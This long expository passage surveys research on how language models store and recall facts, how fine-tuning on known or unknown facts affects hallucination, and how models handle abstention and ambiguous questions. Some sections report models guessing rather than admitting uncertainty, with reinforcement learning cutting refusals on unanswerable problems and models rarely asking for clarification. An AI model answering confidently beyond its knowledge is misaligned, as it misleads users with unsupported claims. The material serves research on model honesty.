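Knowing where Dante and a thousand other people were born doesn't help someone work out where Chaucer was born. Training on easy examples therefore cannot supply facts that a model never stored, and at best helps it produce the ones it has.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) show this limit in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They collected 170 answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2-S, a base model, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on other facts of the same kinds, such as where places are and who founded organisations. Some training sets contained only facts the model already answered reliably, and others contained only unknown facts. With every training set, the model answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. Even these correct answers may have been guesses,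 since a name often hints at a country.

In this section, an easy fact is one that many documents mention. Facts that rarely appear in a model's pretraining text are called long-tail knowledge, because a graph of how often each fact appears has a few very high counts and a long tail of low ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes rare diseases, local laws, and the history of places whose records reached the internet late in this category. It also includes events after the training data ends, which a model cannot have stored.

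### How often a fact appears

An early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023), estimated how many pretraining documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, it counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten counted documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts are rough, since in a sample of 300 counted documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

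People who could read the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't harder in other ways. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that those documents had caused the higher accuracy. The second model had about 30% less training data, so it was slightly worse in general, but that is unlikely to explain a drop that depended on the number of documents removed.

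One estimate, based on the trend across model sizes, is that a model would need between a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the largest model tested and assumes that only size changes.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put model size and topic frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas, and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. For 16 of the models, the best fit was:

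Recall quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the Rasch model, which runs from 0 to 1. A 70-billion-parameter model would score about 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.25 on a topic with a thousand. A model ten times as large would score about 0.60 on the topic with a thousand works. So a tenfold increase in size makes up for roughly a thousandfold decrease in the number of works.

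Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. But size did not remove the difference between topics. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, a topic with only 32 works.

The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores. The evidence is correlational because nobody varied how often a topic appeared in the training data. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other researchers organised the comparison with human ratings. Those ratings agreed with the service 94% of the time.

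A model that answers a question wrongly may still have stored the fact, so fine-tuning on easy questions might improve its recall. Fine-tuning changes neither the model's size nor its pretraining text, so it could do little if those two things completely determined recall.

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

A model that can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may never have stored the answer, Oasis, or may have stored it but failed to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding, which is whether a model has stored a fact, from recall, which is whether it can produce the fact when asked.

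They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test encoding, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, about 116 words on average, and had it complete the sentence. In a second task, they replaced the last sentence with a question. The article text recreates the context in which the fact probably appeared during pretraining. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers were correct on at least one of the two tasks.

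The recall test removed the article and asked four questions. Two ran in the same direction as the article ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"), with two wordings of each. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it passed the same threshold on all four. Models answered the recall questions both with and without "thinking", a chain of thought before the answer. The encoding tests never allowed thinking, because a model might use it to work out a fact it hadn't stored.

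This gives five possible results for a fact:

- The model has not stored it and does not know it.
- The model has stored it but does not know it, even with thinking.
- The model has stored it and knows it without thinking.
- The model has stored it but knows it only with thinking.
- The model does not seem to have stored it but gets it right with thinking, perhaps by inference.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without thinking. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall without it, compared with at most 20% of those it had not encoded.

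Rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Thinking raised recall by 20 percentage points for the least visited pages and 11 for the most visited.

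Smaller models had encoded far fewer of the facts. A Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters had failed to encode 85% of them, so it would have missed most of the facts even with perfect recall. The model with 27 billion parameters had failed to encode 23%, but facts that it had encoded and could not recall were more common.

Some of the difference between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model has encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it knows the fact only if it answers all four recall questions correctly. If a model answered each recall question correctly for 93% of facts, and its failures were independent, it would know only 75% of them. The direction of the question mattered more than its wording, which made no significant difference. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question ran in the same direction as the article, compared with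 74% when it ran in reverse.

Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the model only had to choose among four answers. This suggests that models often store a link well enough to recognise the answer but not to produce it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likewise reports that recall and recognition appear at different points in training.

The encoding figures probably overstate how much models store in general. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when choosing pretraining text, and many other websites repeat its content. Even the least visited Wikipedia page is more prominent than the only newspaper report about the architect of a small town's library. Calderon and colleagues also discarded a fact if a web search gave more than one answer to any of its questions. This left about 2,200 of 5,000 candidates, all of them stated clearly on the web. Finally, the article's opening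 text may contain clues that help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers.

The best models therefore have a good deal of stored knowledge about facts like these, and practice might help them recall it. They may have stored nothing about facts with much less support, so practice may not help with those.

### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

Writing out steps can help a model remember a king's name, though why it helps is less obvious than with a long sum. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons, using models that let users turn thinking on or off.

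Reasoning helps partly because it lets the model do more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the extra length probably mattered. On the harder set, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

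The other reason is that related facts help the model find the right one. With thinking turned off, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. When allowed to think, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the prompt included the first nine kings. Filler text of the same length in place of the list didn't work.

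This method can also mislead the model, because the related facts may be false. When all the facts in the reasoning were true, 41.4% of final answers on the harder set were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. The model probably states more false facts on harder questions, which would exaggerate the difference. But a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

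These experiments show that a model may need a better way of searching its memory, and it could in principle practise this on facts it knows well. However, the experiments did not train the models on easy facts.

### Practice on well-known facts

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, directly tested the effect of training on easy data. They split sets of factual questions into a better-known half and a lesser-known half, fine-tuned Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on one half or the other, and tested the models on separate questions. They estimated how well known a fact was from its subject's popularity on Wikipedia for PopQA and EntityQuestions, and from the base model's prediction error for history questions from MMLU.

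Training on the better-known half of the examples gave higher accuracy than training on the lesser-known half, by 7 points on MMLU, 6 on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions. It also did about as well as training on both halves. On MMLU, training on only the best-known 30% of examples beat training on the whole set by up to 2.5 points, so the other 70% seem to have done some harm.

The popular facts might have had more useful answers, or come from easier types of question. To rule out both possibilities, Ghosal and colleagues made two training sets in which the answer was always "USA" for questions about a country, "soccer" for a sport and "actor" for an occupation. The questions in one set were about popular subjects, such as Chrysler and the actor Vanessa Angel, while those in the other were about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. The test questions had other answers, so a model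 that had only learned to output "actor" would get them wrong.

Accuracy was 20.1% before training, 37.4% after training on obscure subjects and 44.5% after training on popular ones. If we count popular subjects as easy and obscure ones as hard, training on easy subjects recovered (44.5 − 20.1) / (37.4 − 20.1), or 141%, of the supervision gap. This differs slightly from the usual measure because the test included subjects of every level of popularity. Some of the gain from either set may come from learning to give short answers, since the scoring required an exact match.

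Training on popular subjects helped most on questions about less popular ones, which is the case that matters for easy-to-hard generalization. Models trained on either set did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the advantage of training on popular subjects appeared as less popular questions were included. If models did best on the kind of fact they had trained on, that advantage would have been largest on popular subjects.

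### How training can hide a stored fact

Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a very simple transformer. To answer "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", the model can use the name, which may point to a fact about this person, and the word "occupation", which points only to common occupations such as "actor". Attention determines how much weight each gets.

They define the salience of a fact, which measures how strongly the model has stored it:

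Salience = φ(*a*)ᵀ *W* φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the subject, *a* is the correct answer, and φ turns each into a list of numbers. The matrix *W* holds the associations the model learned in pretraining. The result is a number that measures how strongly the subject's name alone points to the correct answer. In this model, salience grows as the fact appears more often during pretraining.

Suppose the word "occupation" gives "actor" a score of 1. Vanessa Angel's name gives "actor" a score of 4, because the model has read about her many times, while Edwin Wallock's gives it only 0.2. Training shifts attention toward whichever part of the question gives the correct answer a higher score, so training on Vanessa Angel shifts it toward her name, while training on Edwin Wallock shifts it toward the word "occupation". Because that word appears in every such question, the second shift also affects questions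 about other people's occupations.

An obscure botanist's name might give "botanist" a score of 2, while the word "occupation" gives "actor" a score of 1. If the name and "occupation" each get half the attention, "botanist" scores 0.5 × 2 = 1 and "actor" scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the model answers correctly. After training on many people like Edwin Wallock, the name might get only 0.2 of the attention. Then "botanist" scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and "actor" scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the model answers "actor". It would still answer correctly for a famous botanist whose name gives "botanist" a score of 6, since 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 is more than 0.8.

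The association between the obscure botanist and his or her occupation is still in *W*, but the model gives it too little weight. This explains why the choice of training facts made little difference for popular subjects and a larger difference for obscure ones.

The explanation may not fully apply to real language models, because they have many layers. But Llama-7B did attend more to the subject's name when trained on popular subjects than when trained on obscure ones. The researchers also used an artificial dataset to make sure that the model had seen every fact in pretraining. Training on popular facts was still better, even when the model could recall every fact in its original format, and the advantage shrank with more pretraining. So training on facts the model has already seen can still do harm if it has stored them weakly.

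### The best-known facts are not always the best examples

In their 2024 experiments with PaLM 2-S, Gekhman and colleagues found that the most strongly stored facts did not make the best training examples. They sorted facts into four groups by showing the model each question in ten prompts, each with different solved examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones.

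A fact was "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was correct in all ten prompts, and "maybe known" if that answer was correct in only some of them. It was "weakly known" if the most probable answer was never correct but some sampled answers were, and "unknown" if no answer was correct. The table shows accuracy after training on sets of equal size from each group. Training either stopped when accuracy on separate questions was highest or continued for 50 passes through the data.

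| Training facts | All test facts, stopped early | "Maybe known" test facts, stopped early | All test facts, 50 passes | "Highly known" test facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 60.1% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 69.9% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 59.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 52.9% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 67.6% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

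Facts that the model sometimes recalled were the most useful for training. Training on them instead of highly known facts raised accuracy on similar test facts by almost 10 points, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. Perhaps a model that already answers every training question correctly has little left to learn, as with the easy mathematics problems that Pikus and colleagues used.

This is more consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' results than it may seem. In the collection that Gekhman and colleagues sorted, 24% of facts were highly known and 23% were maybe known, so the better-known half would contain roughly those two groups, although the two studies used different models and measures. It seems sensible to train on facts that the model can recall, but not every time.

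### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

Training on unknown facts gave the lowest accuracy on separate questions, and accuracy was much lower after 50 passes than after a few. PaLM 2-S learned the unknown facts slowly. When its accuracy was highest, it had learned most of the known training examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point, but they lowered it later, as the model learned them.

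Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to this pattern:

Test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and *U* is the same share for unknown examples. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6% if the model learns only the known half and 36.4% if it learns both. Learning the unknown half therefore cancels the whole benefit of learning the known half. The formula fitted well, but it describes one model and one kind of question.

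Training a model on locations it didn't know could also lower its accuracy on other kinds of question, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 facts it always got right and 8,000 it never got right, and tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on the test facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed near 96%.

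In one experiment, a model learned which country each of a set of invented place names was in. Some names were realistic combinations of parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning the codes never lowered it by more than 4. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 names, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of mixture, and 10.3 for the most realistic names.

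Kaplan and colleagues conclude that learning new facts interferes with stored facts about subjects that the language model represents similarly. For example, when the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes slightly more inclined to place Milan there. In their simplified model of memory, the effect on Milan is proportional to the overlap between the two names' representations. Learning a fact about a random code changes the memory just as much, but the code's representation overlaps so little with Milan's that the stored fact about Milan barely changes.

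A general habit of guessing doesn't easily explain this, since the model had to learn the same number of unknown facts in each case. But the result doesn't rule out such a habit, and both causes could contribute. Random codes look nothing like real places, so a model could learn to guess about codes without guessing about cities. The test with invented places also covered only one kind of question, so it doesn't explain why learning about locations should harm answers about founders.

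A result from Kaplan and colleagues is also in some tension with Ghosal and colleagues' account. When training could change only the attention layers, the model learned almost none of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the facts it had known. If poor attention to names were the main cause of forgetting, this training should have caused more forgetting. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had recalled every time, and in Ghosal and colleagues' model those facts can best survive a loss of attention. A test on weakly stored facts would be more informative.

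The two studies of unknown facts suggest different remedies. Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping training early or removing the unknown examples. Kaplan and colleagues show that a model can learn new facts with much less forgetting. They kept a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalized the model when its predictions moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on previously known facts then fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. This makes fine-tuning a safer way to add rare facts, but someone still has to provide each fact.

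None of the three studies shows that forgotten facts are erased. Kaplan and colleagues note that the interference may damage a model's ability to recall a fact without erasing it, so some of this forgetting would be another recall failure.

### More accurate answers or fewer of them

Outside these experiments, a training example usually contains more than one fact. A training answer to "Tell me about the history of Lisbon" might contain twenty claims, of which the model had already learned fifteen. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote such answers to remove the claims that the base model hadn't learned. For each claim, they asked the base model five questions and sampled two answers to each. They kept the claim if the model gave a supporting answer to at least two of the questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two.

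They then varied the share of known claims in the training answers for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and asked it for biographies of 500 people. When all the claims in training were known, Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies. That figure was 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were, so training on half unknown claims was about as harmful as training on only unknown claims.

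The improvement came with a large loss of coverage. The model trained only on known claims refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 for the model trained on the half-and-half mixture, although both training sets contained the same number of refusals. Its supported claims fell from 4,268 to 2,679, and its unsupported claims from about 6,500 to 2,500. It had become more cautious, and there is no sign that it recalled more. The training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims when all were known and 13.8 in the mixture, which may have had some effect.

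The same trade-off appears when a model learns to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to respond "I don't know" to the training questions it could not already answer. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered all of them. But the share of all test questions it answered correctly fell from 43.0% to about 36%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Most people would accept fewer correct answers about drug doses, for example, in exchange for fewer wrong ones.

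Researchers may also be able to use a model's internal activations to choose better training claims. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), filtering claims this way worked better than checking them against external documents, and some of the gain carried over to other subject areas. Because the facts differ between areas, this fits the idea that training changes how a model uses its knowledge.

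### Looking the fact up

A model can still answer a question about a fact it hasn't stored if the prompt contains that fact. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the question. Kandpal and colleagues gave models the three Wikipedia paragraphs that a standard keyword search ranked highest. Accuracy improved at every level of rarity, and most for rare facts.

When given a passage that was certain to contain the answer, models did better on rare facts than on common ones. People showed the same pattern, so passages about rare subjects may be easier to read. The search program, however, was somewhat less likely to find the right passage for a rare fact.

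With retrieval, a model also no longer has to recall the year a lighthouse was first lit, but it has to learn to find that year in a paragraph and use it correctly. It can learn this from familiar subjects, because reading a date in a passage works the same way whether the lighthouse is famous or obscure. Training on questions about invented people, for instance, made Cheng and colleagues' model better at using facts from the prompt.

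## Ambiguous questions and unclear standards of success

Some requests are hard because the wording allows several answers, because people disagree about which answer is right, or because nobody has said what a good result would look like. Researchers use "ambiguous" for more than one of these problems, and also for something quite different.

A question may have several readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The person asking probably has one film in mind, so a short question would resolve the ambiguity.

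People may also disagree about the answer itself. For *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues had five Americans judge whether each of about 10,750 tweets was offensive. One tweet suggested setting fire to Fox News, "metaphorically". Two of the five judged it offensive and three did not. Asking the writer for clarification might not bring them closer to agreement.

In work on training data, an "ambiguous" example can be one on which a particular model's predictions keep changing during training. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) includes a sentence in which a dog runs up to Leslie and away from Lawrence because one of them has soap for its bath. People can tell that Lawrence has the soap, but the model kept changing its answer.

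### Why clear questions teach little about asking

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 questions that each have one reading and one correct answer. The model could get them all right by always answering immediately. It could also get them all right by checking each question for a second reading and asking for clarification only when it finds one. Both policies give the same responses on these questions, so the data provide no reason to prefer the second. Training also tends to favour simpler policies, and always answering is simpler.

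Long sums are different, because a short sum at least gives practice at carrying. A clear question gives no practice at asking.

The usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one can make this problem worse, because guessing then never scores lower than abstaining, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) measured the effect on mathematical word problems that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of them before standard reinforcement learning and only 8% afterwards, so training made the model worse at this harder task.

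Rewarding a model for abstaining does not by itself teach it when to abstain. In one experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a small model could either attempt a school mathematics problem or say "I don't know" for a guaranteed reward. Before training, about 70% of its attempts were correct. If a correct answer earns 1, an attempt earns about 0.7 on average, more than a guaranteed 0.5 but less than a guaranteed 0.8. Depending on the size of the rewards, the trained model attempted nearly every problem or almost none. It could have earned more by abstaining only on the problems it was likely to get wrong, but it did not learn to identify them.

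Recent methods therefore train on both answerable and unanswerable questions. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model earns 1 for a correct answer to an answerable question, 0 for a wrong one and -1 for "I don't know". On unanswerable questions, it earns some credit for abstaining and more for correctly naming the missing information. If the training set had only answerable questions, this scheme would teach the model never to abstain. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) also uses both kinds and has the model state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it.

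Both methods need examples of ambiguous questions, although these may be easy to make by removing context from clear questions, as in *Why Don't You Know?*. A few might be enough if the model learned to detect a second reading during pretraining.

### Noticing ambiguity without asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether models notice ambiguity and whether they act on it. It used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. Ten models answered each question and, in a separate test, judged whether it was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5-nano, then checked which answers contained a clarifying question. All ten models are now old, but the study is useful because it compares the two abilities on the same questions.

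The table shows results for six of the models, without any supporting documents in the prompt.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
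| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Nine of the ten models judged more than half of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, yet none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. GPT-4.1 recognised about 434 of the 575 as ambiguous and asked for clarification on about two. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it asked just as often about clear questions.

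The models were worse at recognising ambiguity than the second column suggests, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average accuracy across ambiguous and clear questions, at 62%, where random guessing would get 50%. So the models had less hidden knowledge to act on than it first appears.

There are two other reasons for caution. Su and Cardie's prompt asked for a direct answer, which may have discouraged clarifying questions. Some of AmbigQA's labels are also wrong. Tang and colleagues found that the dataset labels "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous, although it is a request for two facts. Wrong labels make models look worse at recognizing ambiguity than they are, but they can't explain why models hardly ever asked clarifying questions.

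Retrieved documents help with rare facts but don't show which film the user had in mind, and they made clarifying questions even rarer. With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The models seemed to treat the passages as a sign that the question was answerable.

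Su and Cardie blame training that rewards helpful-looking answers more than admissions of uncertainty. *Honesty over Accuracy* also found that leading 2025 models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when more than 10% of their answers were wrong and the prompt warned of severe penalties for mistakes. It concludes that the models can abstain but have an ingrained habit of answering.

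Somewhat newer models ask more often when they have an explicit way to do so. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models worked on incompletely specified office tasks in a simulated company and could use a tool to question the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, GPT-5.2 first asked on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% of the way through, after they had done much of the work by guessing.

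### Readings the model does not know

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to ask a clarifying question only if different readings of a question lead to different answers. Under this rule, the model should ask for clarification of "Who won the election?" but not of a question about the year the Second World War began.

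Tang and colleagues argue that the right response also depends on what the model knows. They distinguish world ambiguity, which covers all of a question's correct answers, from model ambiguity, which covers only the answers the model can give. A model that knows both films has two answers to the Jungle Book question, while a model that knows nothing about the 1967 film has one. Under their rule, the model abstains if it has no valid answer, answers if it has one, and asks for clarification if it has two or more.

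To apply this rule, they need to find out which answers a model has. Their method, CircleClar, works in four steps:

- The model lists all plausible answers to the question, six times over.
- For each answer on the combined list, it writes a clearer question that should have only that answer.
- It then answers the clearer question ten times.
- CircleClar keeps the original answer if it is the most common result and comes up at least six times.

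For example, if the model proposes Sterling Holloway, it might write the question "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film?" and should then give the same answer again. A made-up answer is less likely to pass this test.

Tang and colleagues scored each list of answers for accuracy and completeness on 100 questions they had checked by hand. With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar scored 74% and the next-best method scored 64%. With the stronger GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored 69% and an older method scored 78%, so CircleClar's extra steps helped mainly with weaker models.

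The rule is open to objection because a model that knows only the 2016 film may answer "Scarlett Johansson", which gives a user who meant the 1967 film a wrong answer with no warning. If the model knows that both films exist but not who voiced the snake in one of them, it would do better to say which film its answer refers to. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out interpretations that a model can recognise but not answer.

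Still, the distinction matters for training, because a label that suits one model may not suit another. If a model's knowledge includes only one film, an example with the response "Which film?" trains it to produce a question that its knowledge doesn't justify. Training on unknown facts creates a similar problem, since a model may learn to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

### One account of a disputed fact

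A model may also give only one of two answers it has learned. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about facts on which published sources differ, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The models had no access to documents, and the prompt instructed them to state every value they recalled if reputable sources disagreed, so they did not have to choose one.

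The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for only 52.4% of the questions. It gave only one account for 45.3% and failed on the remaining 2.4%. Pan and colleagues found 206 questions for which none of the 32 models gave both accounts.

How often the rarer account appears in training data seems to matter most for whether a model gives a complete answer. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each account in a public collection of web text, which stood in for the models' undisclosed training data. A one-standard-deviation increase in support for the rarer account was associated with a 15-point rise in complete answers, while the same increase for the more common account was associated with a 4-point fall. These are correlations, but they fit what Kandpal and colleagues found about rare facts in general.

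The models had stored some of the accounts they left out. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol gave both accounts for 45% of the questions, compared with 31% with it off. In the smallest Qwen3.5 models, reasoning slightly reduced the share of complete answers, and one of them reasoned its way to treating a single date as the consensus.

Some omissions are arguably not mistakes. Models that gave both of Mother Teresa's dates usually explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th, which she regarded as her true birthday. A model that gave only the 26th answered correctly but received only partial credit. Another question requires both the original and the corrected vote count. The benchmark therefore measures how completely a model recalls what sources have reported, which can differ from how well it identifies where informed people still disagree. Its 1,094 questions come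 from 402 underlying disagreements, so it is also smaller than it looks.

Pan and colleagues did not train any models. But factual questions with one accepted answer would probably be poor training for this task, because a model that always stops after the first account would get them all right.

### Training on agreement and testing on disagreement

Experiments that train a model only on clear items and test it on ambiguous ones are very rare. The most direct one, by Leonardelli and colleagues, concerns disagreement between people. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, to label tweets as offensive or not. One training set contained 900 tweets on which all five judges agreed, and another contained 900 on which they split three to two. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged tweets that were offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flagged, and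 have a maximum of 1.

| Training tweets | Tested on unanimous tweets | Tested on 4–1 splits | Tested on 3–2 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 unanimous | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 900 with 3–2 splits | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |
| 1,800 unanimous or with 4–1 splits | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |

On the tweets that divided the judges, the model scored 0.552 after training on clear cases, almost as high as the 0.567 it scored after training on divided ones. If we take 0.5 as the score for guessing, neither training set improved much on it, so the supervision gap was small, and training on clear cases recovered 78% of it (0.052/0.067). At most about 770 divided tweets were available for testing, so the difference between the two scores could easily be chance.

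The majority label on tweets that divided annotators contained some information. When Leonardelli and colleagues replaced those labels with random ones in the training data, the average score over all the test tweets fell from 0.639 to 0.505.

However, this experiment does not test whether a model recognises disagreement. A model earned credit for matching the majority when the judges split three to two, and it had no way to report the split. BERT did poorly when Leonardelli and colleagues tried to train it to separate tweets that divided the judges from clear ones, though they describe this work as preliminary.

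Evidence from medical images is weaker. In *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021), seven annotators labelled each image. Training without the images on which two or three of them dissented gave about the same performance as training on all the images. But the score covers all the test images together, so it doesn't show how well the model did on the disputed ones.

There seems to be no published experiment that trains a language model only on clear questions and then measures how often it asks for clarification when a question has several readings. The closest result is the fall in refusals after reinforcement learning, but the problems in that case had no answer at all. Researchers could test this fairly simply by training one copy of a model on clear questions and another on a mix of clear and ambiguous ones, leaving a third untrained, and recording how often each asks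 for clarification on both kinds of question. They would need both rates because a model that always asks would get every ambiguous question right.

### Examples on which a model wavers

*Dataset Cartography* might seem to fill this gap, since its main finding is that "ambiguous" examples make good training data. Swayamdipta and colleagues recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct label of each training example after every pass through the data. They then calculated two numbers:

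Confidence = average of the recorded probabilities

Variability = standard deviation of the recorded probabilities

Suppose the probabilities after five passes are 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. Confidence is 0.54 and variability is 0.27, so the model's predictions are unstable. An example whose probability stays near 0.98 has high confidence and almost no variability, and is called easy to learn. If the probability stays near 0.05, the example is hard to learn. These measures follow a single model through its training, whereas the Rasch bins rank questions by how many models fail them.

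They trained RoBERTa-large, another early transformer, on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences like the one about the dog. They tested the resulting models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older, separate set of similar sentences.

| Training examples | New WinoGrande sentences | Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
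| Third with highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third with lowest confidence | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |

A model trained on the third of examples with the highest variability did better on the separate test than one trained on the whole dataset, and Swayamdipta and colleagues found similar gains on three other datasets. One possible reason is that the model gets the easiest examples right by using superficial cues that don't carry over to new sentences. But easy examples were necessary. When they trained the model on only the 17% of examples with the highest variability, it did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of these with easy examples was enough to make training work.

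Many of the hard-to-learn examples were hard because their labels were wrong. In one example, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy, the question is which of them was careless, and the label is Amy. A model that has learned the right pattern from thousands of other sentences will keep choosing Cynthia, so the probability it assigns to Amy stays low.

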